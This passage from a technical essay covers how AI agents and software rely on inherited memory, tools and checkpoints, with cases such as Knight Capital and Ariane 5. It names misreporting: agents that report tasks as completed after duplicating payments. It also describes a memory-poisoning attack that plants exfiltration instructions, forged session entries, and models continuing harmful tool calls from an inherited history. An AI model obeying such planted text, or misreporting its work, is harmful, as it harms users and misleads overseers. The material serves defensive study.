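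For the vehicle, the $500 is the expected cost of stopping in traffic, based on a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 million collision. That risk mostly disappears once the vehicle has parked, so it makes sense to finish the current stretch and not begin another trip. The figure for one missing record is as high as $20 million because the same software drives every vehicle in the fleet. If nobody can find the cause of a crash, the fault stays in all of them, as the Therac-25's typing fault remained after the first overdose in Tyler.

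The plant controller should keep running when it cannot record. The cost of stopping would have to be a hundred times lower to change this answer, so the operator doesn't need precise figures. IEC 62443 likewise protects essential functions when auditing fails. The operator can still reduce the risk by blocking remote commands and program changes until the recorder works again, since the plant can usually run for an hour without either.

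An AI agent that adjusts the plant's temperatures to save energy is different, because the plant can run without it. If the recorder fails, the agent should stop and the controller should hold the last settings. This is safe only if engineers have already checked that the plant can run on fixed settings, and if the agent wasn't halfway through a change.

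## Running on inherited state that nobody has verified

When the refund agent starts a new run, its memory already contains the note "Customer 5512: damage refunds approved". The note is inherited state, which a system starts with but did not produce in its current run. It is also unverified, because nobody has checked its origin or correctness against trusted evidence, such as approval A-12.

Inherited state may already have been verified. The agent inherits its payment tool, for example, but the shop's engineers may have confirmed that the installed copy matches the one they tested. An agent can also rely on unverified state that it did not inherit, as when it summarizes a long complaint and acts on the summary seconds later without checking it. State can also be wrong even when its origin is confirmed. The shop's own agent wrote the note in run 88, but the note overstates what the supervisor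 approved.

| Kind of inherited state | Example at the shop | Evidence to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tools | The payment tool, a downloaded skill | The version that engineers tested |
| Configuration and permissions | The 200-dollar limit, access to the payment account | The shop's current policy |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The note about customer 5512 | The approvals and the payment ledger |
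| Tasks begun by another agent | A half-finished batch of refunds | The ledger and a current instruction |

Agents like OpenClaw inherit all four kinds of state. Pirch and colleagues also describe files that define the agent's identity and scheduled jobs that start it without a new request. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, some of which install their own programs. In February 2026, the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills.

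### Knight Capital's eighth server

On August 1, 2012, old code on one server led Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, to lose more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, the function would have sent orders without end if anything had activated it.

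In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program. The code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so the flag still activated Power Peg on that server. No one else reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

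At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares short. The eventual loss averaged more than $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

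Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers too, so more orders activated it and the problem got worse. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty.

### What a record would have shown, and what a check would have stopped

If Knight had kept an automatic record of the software version on each server, it would have shown on the evening of July 31 that seven servers had the new version and the eighth had the old one. This would have been enough to prevent the loss if somebody had read it, but it is doubtful that anyone would have, given the 97 unread emails.

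The record would probably have been more useful after 9:30. Engineers could have seen which server was different and disconnected it, and they would have had good reason to leave the new code on the others. If the loss grew evenly, stopping the eighth server after ten minutes would have avoided more than three quarters of it.

A check before startup doesn't depend on someone reading a record. A program could have compared the fingerprint of each server's code with that of the approved version and kept offline any server that didn't match. The eighth server would then have received no orders. The SEC suggests an even simpler check, a written procedure for double-checking the installation.

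However, such a check only shows that the installed code matches the approved code. From 2005 until July 2012, the approved code included the defective Power Peg, so all eight servers would have passed. Finding the defect required testing the function itself. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the runaway trading without any knowledge of the code. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders.

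Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million to leftover test data in October 2011. One trading desk was still using the data from a weekend disaster recovery exercise when the market opened on Monday. Knight added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist and made some changes to the trading system involved, but it did not look more broadly at whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

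### Years without trouble

Before August 2012, someone at Knight could have defended leaving Power Peg in place with a familiar argument:

1. The system has run for years without trouble.
2. If its state contained a dangerous fault, the fault would have caused trouble by now.
3. So its state can be trusted.

Premise 2 holds only if past operation used the faulty part, nothing masked the fault, and someone would have noticed any trouble it caused. At Knight, the defect did no harm for seven years because no order activated the function. Orders began to activate it once the flag had a new meaning. The Therac-25 reused software whose faults an earlier machine's hardware had masked.

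The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, is an even clearer example. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket used nearly the same navigation software as Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One function aligned the navigation system before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off. Keeping it running made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4, but had no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and about 37 seconds into the flight a number became too large for the software to convert. The navigation computer shut down, as its specification required, and the backup, which ran the same software, had already failed in the same way. The rocket then veered off course and broke up.

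The board praised the program's documents for their completeness and traceability, but good records did not prevent this failure. The engineers had left three variables, including the one that failed, without protection against such errors, and the board found no justification for this directly in the source code. Nobody had tested the navigation system with Ariane 5's trajectory, although this could have been done on the ground with simulated signals. The board recommended assuming that software is faulty until accepted methods show that it is correct. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* adds that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed.

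Past operation provides some evidence. If each run fails independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 1,000 runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 0.3 percent. But this bound applies only to runs under similar conditions. If a plant has an emergency once every ten years on average, the chance of having none in two years is *e*^(−0.2), or about 82 percent, so a two-year record usually contains no evidence about the emergency procedure.

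The assumption that runs are independent also matters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that without it, more failure-free tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence that a system meets its target. Roughly, a very long streak might mean only that the tests are so alike that passing one almost guarantees passing the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an exception for systems simple enough that they may contain no faults, such as some reactor protection systems, but few people would put a language model agent in that category.

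### The risk of replacing what works

Engineers also have good reasons to leave a working system alone. Changes made after commissioning were a common cause of the control system incidents in the British study. Knight's engineers made their problem worse by returning seven servers to an older version. The Ariane engineers presumably kept the unneeded function because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

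Tasks in progress carry a similar risk. *Do Not Restart* (2026) studies how one model can take over another's unfinished work without undoing or repeating what the other has done. If an agent has paid an invoice but not yet filed the receipt, a successor that starts from the beginning may pay again.

This argument supports caution about replacing inherited state, but it doesn't show that the state is sound. A shop can keep an old payment tool because replacing it today would be risky, and still test it, limit what it can do and plan its replacement.

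### Where checking can end

To verify state, an engineer has to compare it with something, such as a list of approved versions, and that list may be wrong too. Checking the list against another record leads to a verification regress, because that record also needs to be checked.

Examining an agent's memory more closely can't establish whether an authorized person produced it. In *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, He and Yu (2026) consider an authorized and an unauthorized person who each claim to have produced the same new version of an agent's memory. A test that examines only the resulting memory must treat both claims alike, because its input is identical. He and Yu therefore also require evidence about the change, including who approved it and which earlier state it started from. Their test returns "invalid" if the evidence contradicts the claim and "indeterminate" if required evidence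 is missing, as it often will be for an inherited system with lost records.

The test gave the expected answer in all 576 cases of a synthetic benchmark, whereas a comparison of text similarity accepted 60 percent of the invalid changes. But the test still relies on one honest service to supply the evidence and another to sign a receipt for the new state. He and Yu state these assumptions, so an operator at least knows what to protect.

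Engineers can stop tracing state back through earlier versions when they reach a known-good baseline, a saved version that identifiable people tested on a known date. They then have to trust those people and the storage that holds the baseline's fingerprint. A baseline can still be too old for its present use, as when software that had worked on Ariane 4 was reused on Ariane 5 and failed on its first flight.

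They can also measure a computer's start-up with a security chip. Before each piece of software runs, the software already running computes its fingerprint and sends it to the chip. The chip combines it with the value in a special register:

*r*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *H*(*r*ₒₗ𝒹 ‖ *H*(*c*))

Here *c* is the software about to run, and the formula is essentially that of a hash chain. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that starts late can't erase the evidence of what started before it. In a process called hardware attestation, the chip signs the register's value on request, together with a fresh random number, using a key that never leaves the chip. Another computer can then check the signature and compare the value with the expected one.

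The operator now has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the first code that runs and the list of expected values. Attestation also shows only which code started, not whether that code is correct or what happened afterwards. On Knight's eighth server, attestation would have accurately identified the old code. It is poorly suited to an agent's memory, which changes with every run and so has no fixed expected value.

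Direct inspection of the world needs no history. The shop can look up a payment in the bank's records, and an engineer can read a gauge on a pipe. Either source may be wrong, but a second, independent one can expose the error. Inspection can show that a valve is open but not who authorized opening it, and it can't reveal a dormant function such as Power Peg.

### How a rumor becomes a fact in memory

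Agents often compress conversations into short notes, and the compression can remove doubt that was in the original. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. After a user casually mentioned that Alice had been promoted, mem0 stored a dated statement that her clearance was "admin", although she was only allowed to view files. An agent deciding access requests then granted every request that the false clearance would have allowed.

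Kwon also put differently worded versions of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt. The table shows the share of requests that three of the five models wrongly granted.

| Wording of the memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 68% |
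| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents responded to how confidently a claim was worded, and the forged attribution to an official system made no difference. Rewording the claim as tentative usually helped, but adding an "unverified" label beside a firm claim helped much less. With mem0's notes, the label reduced wrongly granted requests from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. When told to distrust the memory, the agents referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

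This can happen without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but later lost that clearance. The agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests when the conversation mentioned the change, but 11 with mem0 and 12 with LangMem when it didn't.

The best remedy was to let the agents also consult a reliable staff directory. With it, all three models in that test made every decision correctly. Telling the memory product to preserve doubt also reduced wrong grants, from 45 to 10 percent. These were small, constructed scenarios, and Kwon guaranteed that the directory was right, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in real companies.

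The note about customer 5512 has the same defect. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call the accumulation of this problem "audit debt" in *Autonomous Research Agents*. Each time an agent reuses a stored conclusion, it implicitly relies on a check somebody made under earlier conditions, and no memory system they examined rechecks the conclusion for its new use.

Compression can also delete the information needed for a check. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that one memory system rebuilt merged notes from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the number of cases that supported each note. The developers now use an automatic test to ensure that this number is kept. However, deleting every note with incomplete sources would discard useful information. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checks notes first against the passages they cite and then against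 the wider history, because some notes are correct but cite too little.

### Why a label of origin can be forged

One response is to label each note with its source and ignore those from untrusted sources. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that signs each note, records which earlier notes it came from, and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted ones. The links between notes are the weak point, because a signature can prove that the agent wrote a note without showing where the agent got the idea.

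*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent paraphrases this in a note that doesn't record the web page as the source. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent finds what appears to be its own advice. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat hostile text, or plant several copies of a claim so that they seem to confirm one another.

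In Louck's solution, software outside the model assigns the label when a note enters memory, based on the channel the information came through. Anything derived from an untrusted source keeps the untrusted label, however the agent rewords it. Such a note can lead to a payment or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves that exact action.

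In tests with eight models, disguised attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time without a defense, 47 percent with a defense that tracked links between entries, and never with Louck's defense. Louck's defense also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources confirmed. However, Louck tested it on a benchmark built for the same paper, and the perfect score depends on correct labels. If an attacker takes over a trusted channel, its notes will carry a trusted label. The chain of checks therefore ends at a channel that has to be trusted, and requiring two sources limits the damage if an attacker takes over one.

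Louck also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the labels assigned at writing, attacks succeeded as often as with no defense. Removing the tamper-evident decision log changed neither the number of successful attacks nor the agent's usefulness. In these tests, the protection came from the rule that used the labels, though the log could still help an investigator.

So the refund agent can ask the supervisor about the note but can't treat it as authorization for a payment. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly connects a note's origin to the specific arguments of a later tool call, so a trusted note about one matter can't justify an action on another.

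### Continuing another agent's task

An unfinished task can be more dangerous to inherit than a note, because it already contains a plan. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in 20 scenarios. A model with weakened safeguards produced the start of each task, ending with a harmful tool call that it had proposed but not yet run. Another model then received this history and an instruction to continue.

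| Model | Harm in normal tasks | Harm when asked directly | Harm when continuing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each model was tested on each scenario once per condition, so the exact rates are uncertain, and the difference for Qwen is too small to mean much. For the other three models, a harmful request was considerably more effective when presented as work in progress than as a direct instruction. When the researchers gave GLM-5.3 Flash only part of the history, it caused harm in 6 of the 22 cases that included a complete tool call and in none of the 38 that didn't.

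This result complicates the case for detailed records. An agent that resumes a task takes as input the same execution history an investigator would use as evidence, and that history can make a harmful step look already decided. Wu and colleagues conclude that an inherited history can pass on facts and plans but not the authority to act. Before an agent changes anything, it should get permission again under the current policy for that specific target.

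A clear handoff can help an agent check the work it inherits. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a handoff between coding agents that separates facts recorded by software, such as the changed files and the latest test result, from the previous agent's interpretation and advice. The successor can rerun the test and treat the advice as a suggestion.

### A plant controller without a history

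Suppose a controller has kept a chemical reactor at about 180 degrees Celsius for two years, while an AI agent made small adjustments to the controller's settings. A new agent is about to take over, but a storage failure has destroyed the records of earlier changes. The controller is set to shut the reactor down automatically at 230 degrees. The old agent's memory contains the note "shutdown limit raised, approved", and an unfinished task calls for heating the reactor to 195 degrees.

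The two quiet years are decent evidence that the controller works near 180 degrees, but they provide no evidence about the shutdown limit, because the temperature never came close to it.

| Response | What it means here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The new agent doesn't take over | The controller keeps its questionable limit |
| Inspect | Engineers compare the settings with the physical equipment | It can't recover the reasons for past changes |
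| Quarantine | The old notes and tasks go where no agent can act on them | It can't be applied to the program running the plant |
| Run with reduced authority | The agent may adjust the temperature only between 178 and 182 degrees | Inherited faults stay in place |
| Rebuild | Engineers set up the controller again from the design documents | Stopping the plant is expensive, and the new setup may have faults of its own |

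Refusing to make adjustments reduces the risk from the agent's own actions, and the plant can probably run without them for a while. But refusing leaves the temperature limit in place, and that limit is the most dangerous part of the inherited state. Inspecting the equipment can show whether the limit is too high. If a plate on the reactor gives a maximum of 210 degrees, a limit of 230 is too high, whoever approved it, and an engineer can lower it without first working out what happened in the past.

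Other settings are harder to judge. For example, a cooling valve may always be slightly open, although the design documents show it closed. Someone may have forgotten to close it, or may have opened it to compensate for a weak pump. An agent that closed the valve could remove a protection the plant now depends on, so engineers should examine the pump first.

The notes and tasks can go into quarantine immediately, because the reactor doesn't need them to keep running. Engineers should still be able to read them, since the note about the raised limit is a useful clue. The new agent shouldn't receive the old agent's permissions automatically. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent taking over work obtain its own authority, recheck the evidence, and reevaluate or hold if conditions have changed.

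Whether to rebuild at once depends on the risks of both the old and the new setup. Let *f* be the chance that the inherited state causes an accident before the next planned shutdown, *g* the same chance for the rebuilt state, *D* the damage from an accident and *C* the cost of stopping now. Rebuilding immediately is worthwhile if

(*f* − *g*) × *D* > *C*

If an accident would cost $200 million and a two-day stop costs $24 million, rebuilding the controller is worth the stop only if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 12 percentage points. It could do that while the shutdown limit is wrong, but correcting the limit is much cheaper than rebuilding. At the next planned shutdown, *C* is close to zero, so even a small reduction in risk would justify a rebuild. Until then, engineers can test the new setup, which lowers *g*, and save a checkpoint of the old one.

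Until then, reduced authority fits the available evidence best because it keeps the agent within conditions the plant has already handled. Engineers can widen the range in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for automated vehicles, in which early restrictions limit the risk while evidence from safe operation accumulates. It also cites work showing that evidence gathered before a software change supports claims about the changed system only with added assumptions, such as that the change was an improvement. The increase to 195 degrees would take the reactor beyond its operating conditions in those two years, so the agent should not resume that task until an engineer has assessed and approved it.

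## Restoring a saved state and resuming work

Resuming from a saved state can do harm even if the operator knows exactly where the state came from. If the refund agent crashes just after paying customer 5512, its latest saved state may still list the refund as unpaid, and the resumed agent could pay it again. A safe recovery therefore also needs evidence of what the agent did after the state was saved.

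### Three ways to recover

The usual method is to restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state. The runtime saves these copies at set points as the agent works, such as after every step. After a failure, the runtime or an operator loads one of these copies, and the agent continues from there, redoing any work it did after that copy was saved. The copy has to include everything the later steps depend on, such as the conversation, the agent's place in the task, the remaining steps and the files it was using. The runtime can use a fingerprint of the copy to confirm that it loaded the state exactly.

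Replay rebuilds the state from recorded events. The runtime restarts the program, and whenever the program would call a model or a tool, the runtime returns the recorded result instead of making the call. The record must therefore contain the input and result of every call, in order, and anything else that can vary between runs, such as clock readings and random numbers. Syed and Silaghi built two replay modes into Pollard. In strict mode, a call without a matching record stops the program, as it does by default in the NovaFabric recorder. Pollard made no outside calls in 155 observations of this mode. In hybrid mode, Pollard makes and records any call that has no match, so the agent can finish its task.

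An operator can also undo effects one by one, starting with the latest. For each effect, the history must contain the target, the earlier value and an operation that reverses the change. The runtime has to save this entry before the effect occurs, or a crash could leave an effect that nobody knows to undo. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, classifies effects as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The refund agent's memory note is reversible, because the shop can put back the old text, while a sent email is irreversible. A mistaken refund is compensatable, since the shop can ask for the money back, but that is a new transaction and the customer may refuse.

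Few agent designs support restoring a saved state and resuming work from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Why a database is easier to restore

A database can cancel an unfinished transaction because all the changes are inside the database, and it normally hides them from other users until the transaction is complete. But an agent's payments and emails take effect in other people's systems. Restoring the agent's checkpoint erases its memory of sending a payment but doesn't return the money.

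A restored agent may also act differently the second time, because repeating a model call can give a different answer. Since the state was saved, the customer may have returned the coffee machine, or the supervisor may have withdrawn permission.

Single-use approvals are a particular problem because the restored state may show a used approval as unused. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated approval service. The service accepted a used approval in both attempts when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but it rejected all used approvals when it kept its own list of them.

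One approval can also trigger the same action several times if several processes resume the same paused task. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that in 36 of 40 test settings, every process that resumed the task carried out the approved action. Requiring each process to first claim the approval in a shared database fixed this by letting only one proceed.

Developers can't always rely on a framework's documentation to learn which steps it will repeat after a restore. The documentation of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, says that a restored run continues "without re-running completed work", but Khan found that CrewAI reran completed steps, including ones with external effects. When Khan killed and restarted a process running LangGraph, another framework, it repeated work that it had already recorded.

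### A refund paid twice

Suppose that run 88 goes wrong just after the supervisor approves the refund.

| Time | What the agent does | Latest checkpoint | Payment service's ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:09:40 | Receives approval A-12 | Approved, not yet paid | No refund |
| 10:09:42 | Requests a refund of 450 dollars | Approved, not yet paid | P-603: 450 dollars |
| 10:09:43 | Crashes before saving the result | Approved, not yet paid | P-603: 450 dollars |
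| 10:12:00 | Resumes from the checkpoint | Approved, not yet paid | P-603: 450 dollars |
| 10:12:02 | Requests the refund again | Approved, not yet paid | P-603 and P-604: 900 dollars |

Saving "paid" before requesting the refund would create the opposite problem. If the agent crashed between the two steps, it would resume with the refund marked as paid, and the customer would get nothing. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows in both orders and interrupted each one between the action and the save. Recovery failed in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the save came first. These rates are so high because the researchers placed every failure at the worst moment, but the results show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem.

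The agent could instead check the ledger before trying again. This works if the first refund is already there, but the request may still be on its way. The agent would then find no refund and send a second request, and the service would eventually process both. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) compared the two cases in 25,930 test runs with simulated services. The six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of runs when it had taken effect and only the confirmation was missing, but in 56 percent when the original request was still on its way.

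A unique operation identifier, which engineers call an idempotency key, prevents the second payment:

1. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates an identifier, such as "refund-A-12", and saves it in the checkpoint.
2. The agent sends the identifier with its request.
3. The payment service pays 450 dollars and stores the identifier with the result, P-603.
4. After the crash, the agent sends the same request with the same identifier.
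5. The service recognizes the identifier and returns P-603 without paying again.

If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the identifier and pays when it receives the retry. If the first request arrives late, the service ignores whichever copy comes second. The service pays only once in either case, so the agent doesn't need to check which one happened.

The runtime should create the identifier, because a model may generate a new one after a restart. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent sends 500 dollars and crashes. After the restore, it sends the money again under a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. In their tests with a simulated bank, all 10 restored runs paid twice, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did.

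*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the identifier from the action:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)

If the identifier depends on the time period, a retry in the next period would get a new identifier, and two legitimate refunds with the same content in one period would share the same identifier. The approval number is a better basis for the shop's identifiers because each approval covers exactly one refund.

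In Li's tests, giving every action that changes something an identifier reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 28 to 4 percent. No duplicates occurred when an agent retried a delayed request with its original identifier. But the outside service has to support identifiers. Sah and colleagues found that adding them reduced the share of trials with duplicates only from 53 to 45 percent, because only three of the 12 test workflows used a service that recognized them. Those three had no duplicates.

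The agent's report is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

### When a valid checkpoint undermines earlier checks

*Safe to Resume?*, published in August 2026, examines the wider problem that an agent may rely on a test or an approval that no longer applies, even when the runtime has restored its checkpoint perfectly. Wu and colleagues tested five systems that save different things.

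| System | What a checkpoint contains | Time of saving |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | After each round of steps |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | By default, after each completed task |
| Hermes, a general-purpose agent | Project files | Before file changes and certain destructive commands |
| Cline, a coding agent | Project files, linked to a point in the task history | After file changes and commands |
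| E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated environments | All files and memory in the environment, including running programs | When the developer requests it |

The researchers ran 347 tasks on each system, 1,735 runs in total, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. They looked for five kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacks something that later steps need | The agent's notes say that a settings file passed validation, but the file has reverted to an unchecked template | 67% |
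| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The notes say that the tests passed, but the restored files date from before the fix | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored list of recipients includes an employee who has since left | 11% |
| A repeated step gives a different result | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the original selection found | 68% |
| The agent loses its record of an outside effect | The agent requests a second access key, and the first stays active with nobody tracking it | 2% |

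The researchers counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task. This is a broad standard, so these figures are not rates of security breaches. The last figure is low because most tasks involved only local files, databases or simulated environments, so an agent that makes payments would probably have this problem much more often.

Much of the variation comes from differences in what each system saves. Every case in which a restored state combined parts from different moments occurred in Hermes or Cline, where a restore can return the files to an earlier point than the conversation. E2B had no such cases and no missing internal state, because it captures files and memory together. But it can't capture the outside world, and its agents could still act differently when they repeated a step.

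Wu and colleagues recommend saving exact values instead of words like "now" or "current state", whose meaning changes after a restore. They found 1,357 such references in the agents' saved states. A checkpoint should also include the procedure the agent was following and the conditions for success, so that a repeated run is less likely to diverge. They recommend handling outside effects with operation identifiers, transactions or a record that a restore doesn't erase.

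All of this assumes that nobody has altered the saved state. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that all three reload saved sessions without an integrity check. When the researchers added a correctly formatted entry to a saved session, each agent passed it to the model as a message from the user, in all eight runs. Doing this requires write access to the user's files, which the agents themselves can have.

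The paper also compares agents with 116 operating-system mechanisms from standard textbooks. It judges 65 missing, including transactions and other protections that make recovery reliable, and only 11 present in essentially the same form. Most of these judgments are less certain than the session tests, because 84 of the 116 rest on the researchers' own reading of documentation and designs.

### Choosing where to resume

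The newest checkpoint contains the most work, but it may also contain the mistake that caused the problem. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, compared restoring the newest checkpoint with restoring the newest approved one. They used 16 scripted scenarios in which a program edited a document or a table and then failed. In 12 scenarios, the two checkpoints were the same. In the other four, the newest checkpoint had failed a check or the rules excluded it for another reason. They then repeated the comparison with 20 documents in which a model had deliberately broken a requirement, such as keeping a certain phrase.

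| Result | Newest copy | Newest approved copy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed starting point, newest copy approved | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Allowed starting point, newest copy not approved | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Allowed starting point, model-written documents | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Valid final result in the last 24 cases | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The zeros follow from the design, because a rule that always takes the newest copy must choose the wrong one when that copy isn't approved. The last row is more informative, because every run that started from a rejected version still ended with a valid result, so nobody could have discovered the bad starting point by checking the finished document.

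Restoring either copy took less work than starting again. When the eighth step failed, restarting from the beginning took 16 attempts in total, while restoring a checkpoint took nine. The two restoring methods did equally well here because the newest copy was always approved.

In another test, Zhang and Liu changed the circumstances after the checkpoint. In some cases, the evidence supporting every saved copy had expired. In others, a copy was still acceptable, but an unresolved outside effect made it unsafe to continue. Their controller made the required decision in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and stopping in 24. Because Zhang and Liu supplied the rules and the facts, the result shows that the controller followed its rules, but not that it could judge a real situation.

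In these tests, a bad starting point did no lasting damage because the repair always succeeded. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) suggests that this is unusual. It collected 129 mistakes that agents had made while handling telecom and banking requests, carrying out series of tool calls, or using simulated personal apps. The researchers saved the state just after each mistake and had 12 models continue from it, for 5,760 runs in total. Depending on the run, the model received either no help, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the mistake, or a repair plan.

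| Help given | Mistake corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Notice | 2% | 2% | 15% |
| Location | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 27% |

A complete recovery meant correcting the mistake and finishing the task without damaging anything the agent had to protect. In conversations with a user, the agent also had to tell the user about the mistake. GPT-6.1-sol had the best results, but it was tested on only 75 of the 129 mistakes, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the averages.

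Some mistakes were impossible to correct, but that explains only part of the failure. The researchers had already corrected 57 of the mistakes themselves, and even with a repair plan, the best model recovered from only 54 percent of the ones it attempted among these.

Finishing the task was again a poor sign of recovery. In the simulated apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

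Together, the two studies suggest that the choice of checkpoint matters most when the agent can't be relied on to repair the mistakes it inherits. Dokme and colleagues always resumed from a point after the mistake, as a system that restores the newest checkpoint might do. They didn't test whether an earlier checkpoint would have helped. Restoring one would remove a mistake from the agent's files, but not a duplicate payment from a customer's account. In nine of the 30 recorded runs they examined state by state, they could identify the exact moment when correction became impossible. In all nine, that moment was the mistaken action itself, so only prevention would have helped.

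### What to check before resuming

Zhang and Liu argue that a system needs permission for a particular combination of starting point and next action. A checkpoint may be sound while the next action is unsafe, as in the refund example. Before the agent resumes, the shop should be able to answer these questions.

| Question | Check for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the checkpoint? | Compare it with a fingerprint stored where the agent can't write |
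| Do its parts belong together? | Confirm that the conversation, order data and task list all date from 10:09:40 |
| Did this version pass its checks, and do they still apply? | Confirm that approval A-12 covers this refund and that the supervisor hasn't withdrawn it |
| What has happened since? | Look for a refund for order 7731 in the payment service's ledger |
| Have permissions or outside data changed? | Read the order and the current refund rules again |
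| Is the next action safe to repeat? | Confirm that the payment service recognizes "refund-A-12" |

Only one process should be able to resume the task, and the number of attempts needs a limit. The count must be stored outside the checkpoint, because otherwise every restore would reset it. In Zhang and Liu's scripted tests, the limit was three recoveries.

If the ledger already shows P-603, the agent should save that result and move on to its next step. If the ledger shows nothing and the service recognizes the identifier, the agent can safely send the request again. If the service doesn't support identifiers and the first request might still be on its way, the agent should leave the refund to a person, who can ask the payment service what happened.

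## What the law and standards require of high-risk systems

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require many AI systems to keep logs automatically. This duty applies only to particular products and uses, which don't include paying refunds, so it probably won't cover the shop's refund agent. The shop still has to follow data protection and accounting law, but the Act doesn't specify what entry 4 should contain or whether the agent should pay when the disk fails.

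### What "high-risk" means

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and lifts. A system can also be high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

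This classification depends very little on how autonomous a system is. A coding agent that can delete a company's live database is usually not high-risk, while a simple program that scores job applicants usually is.

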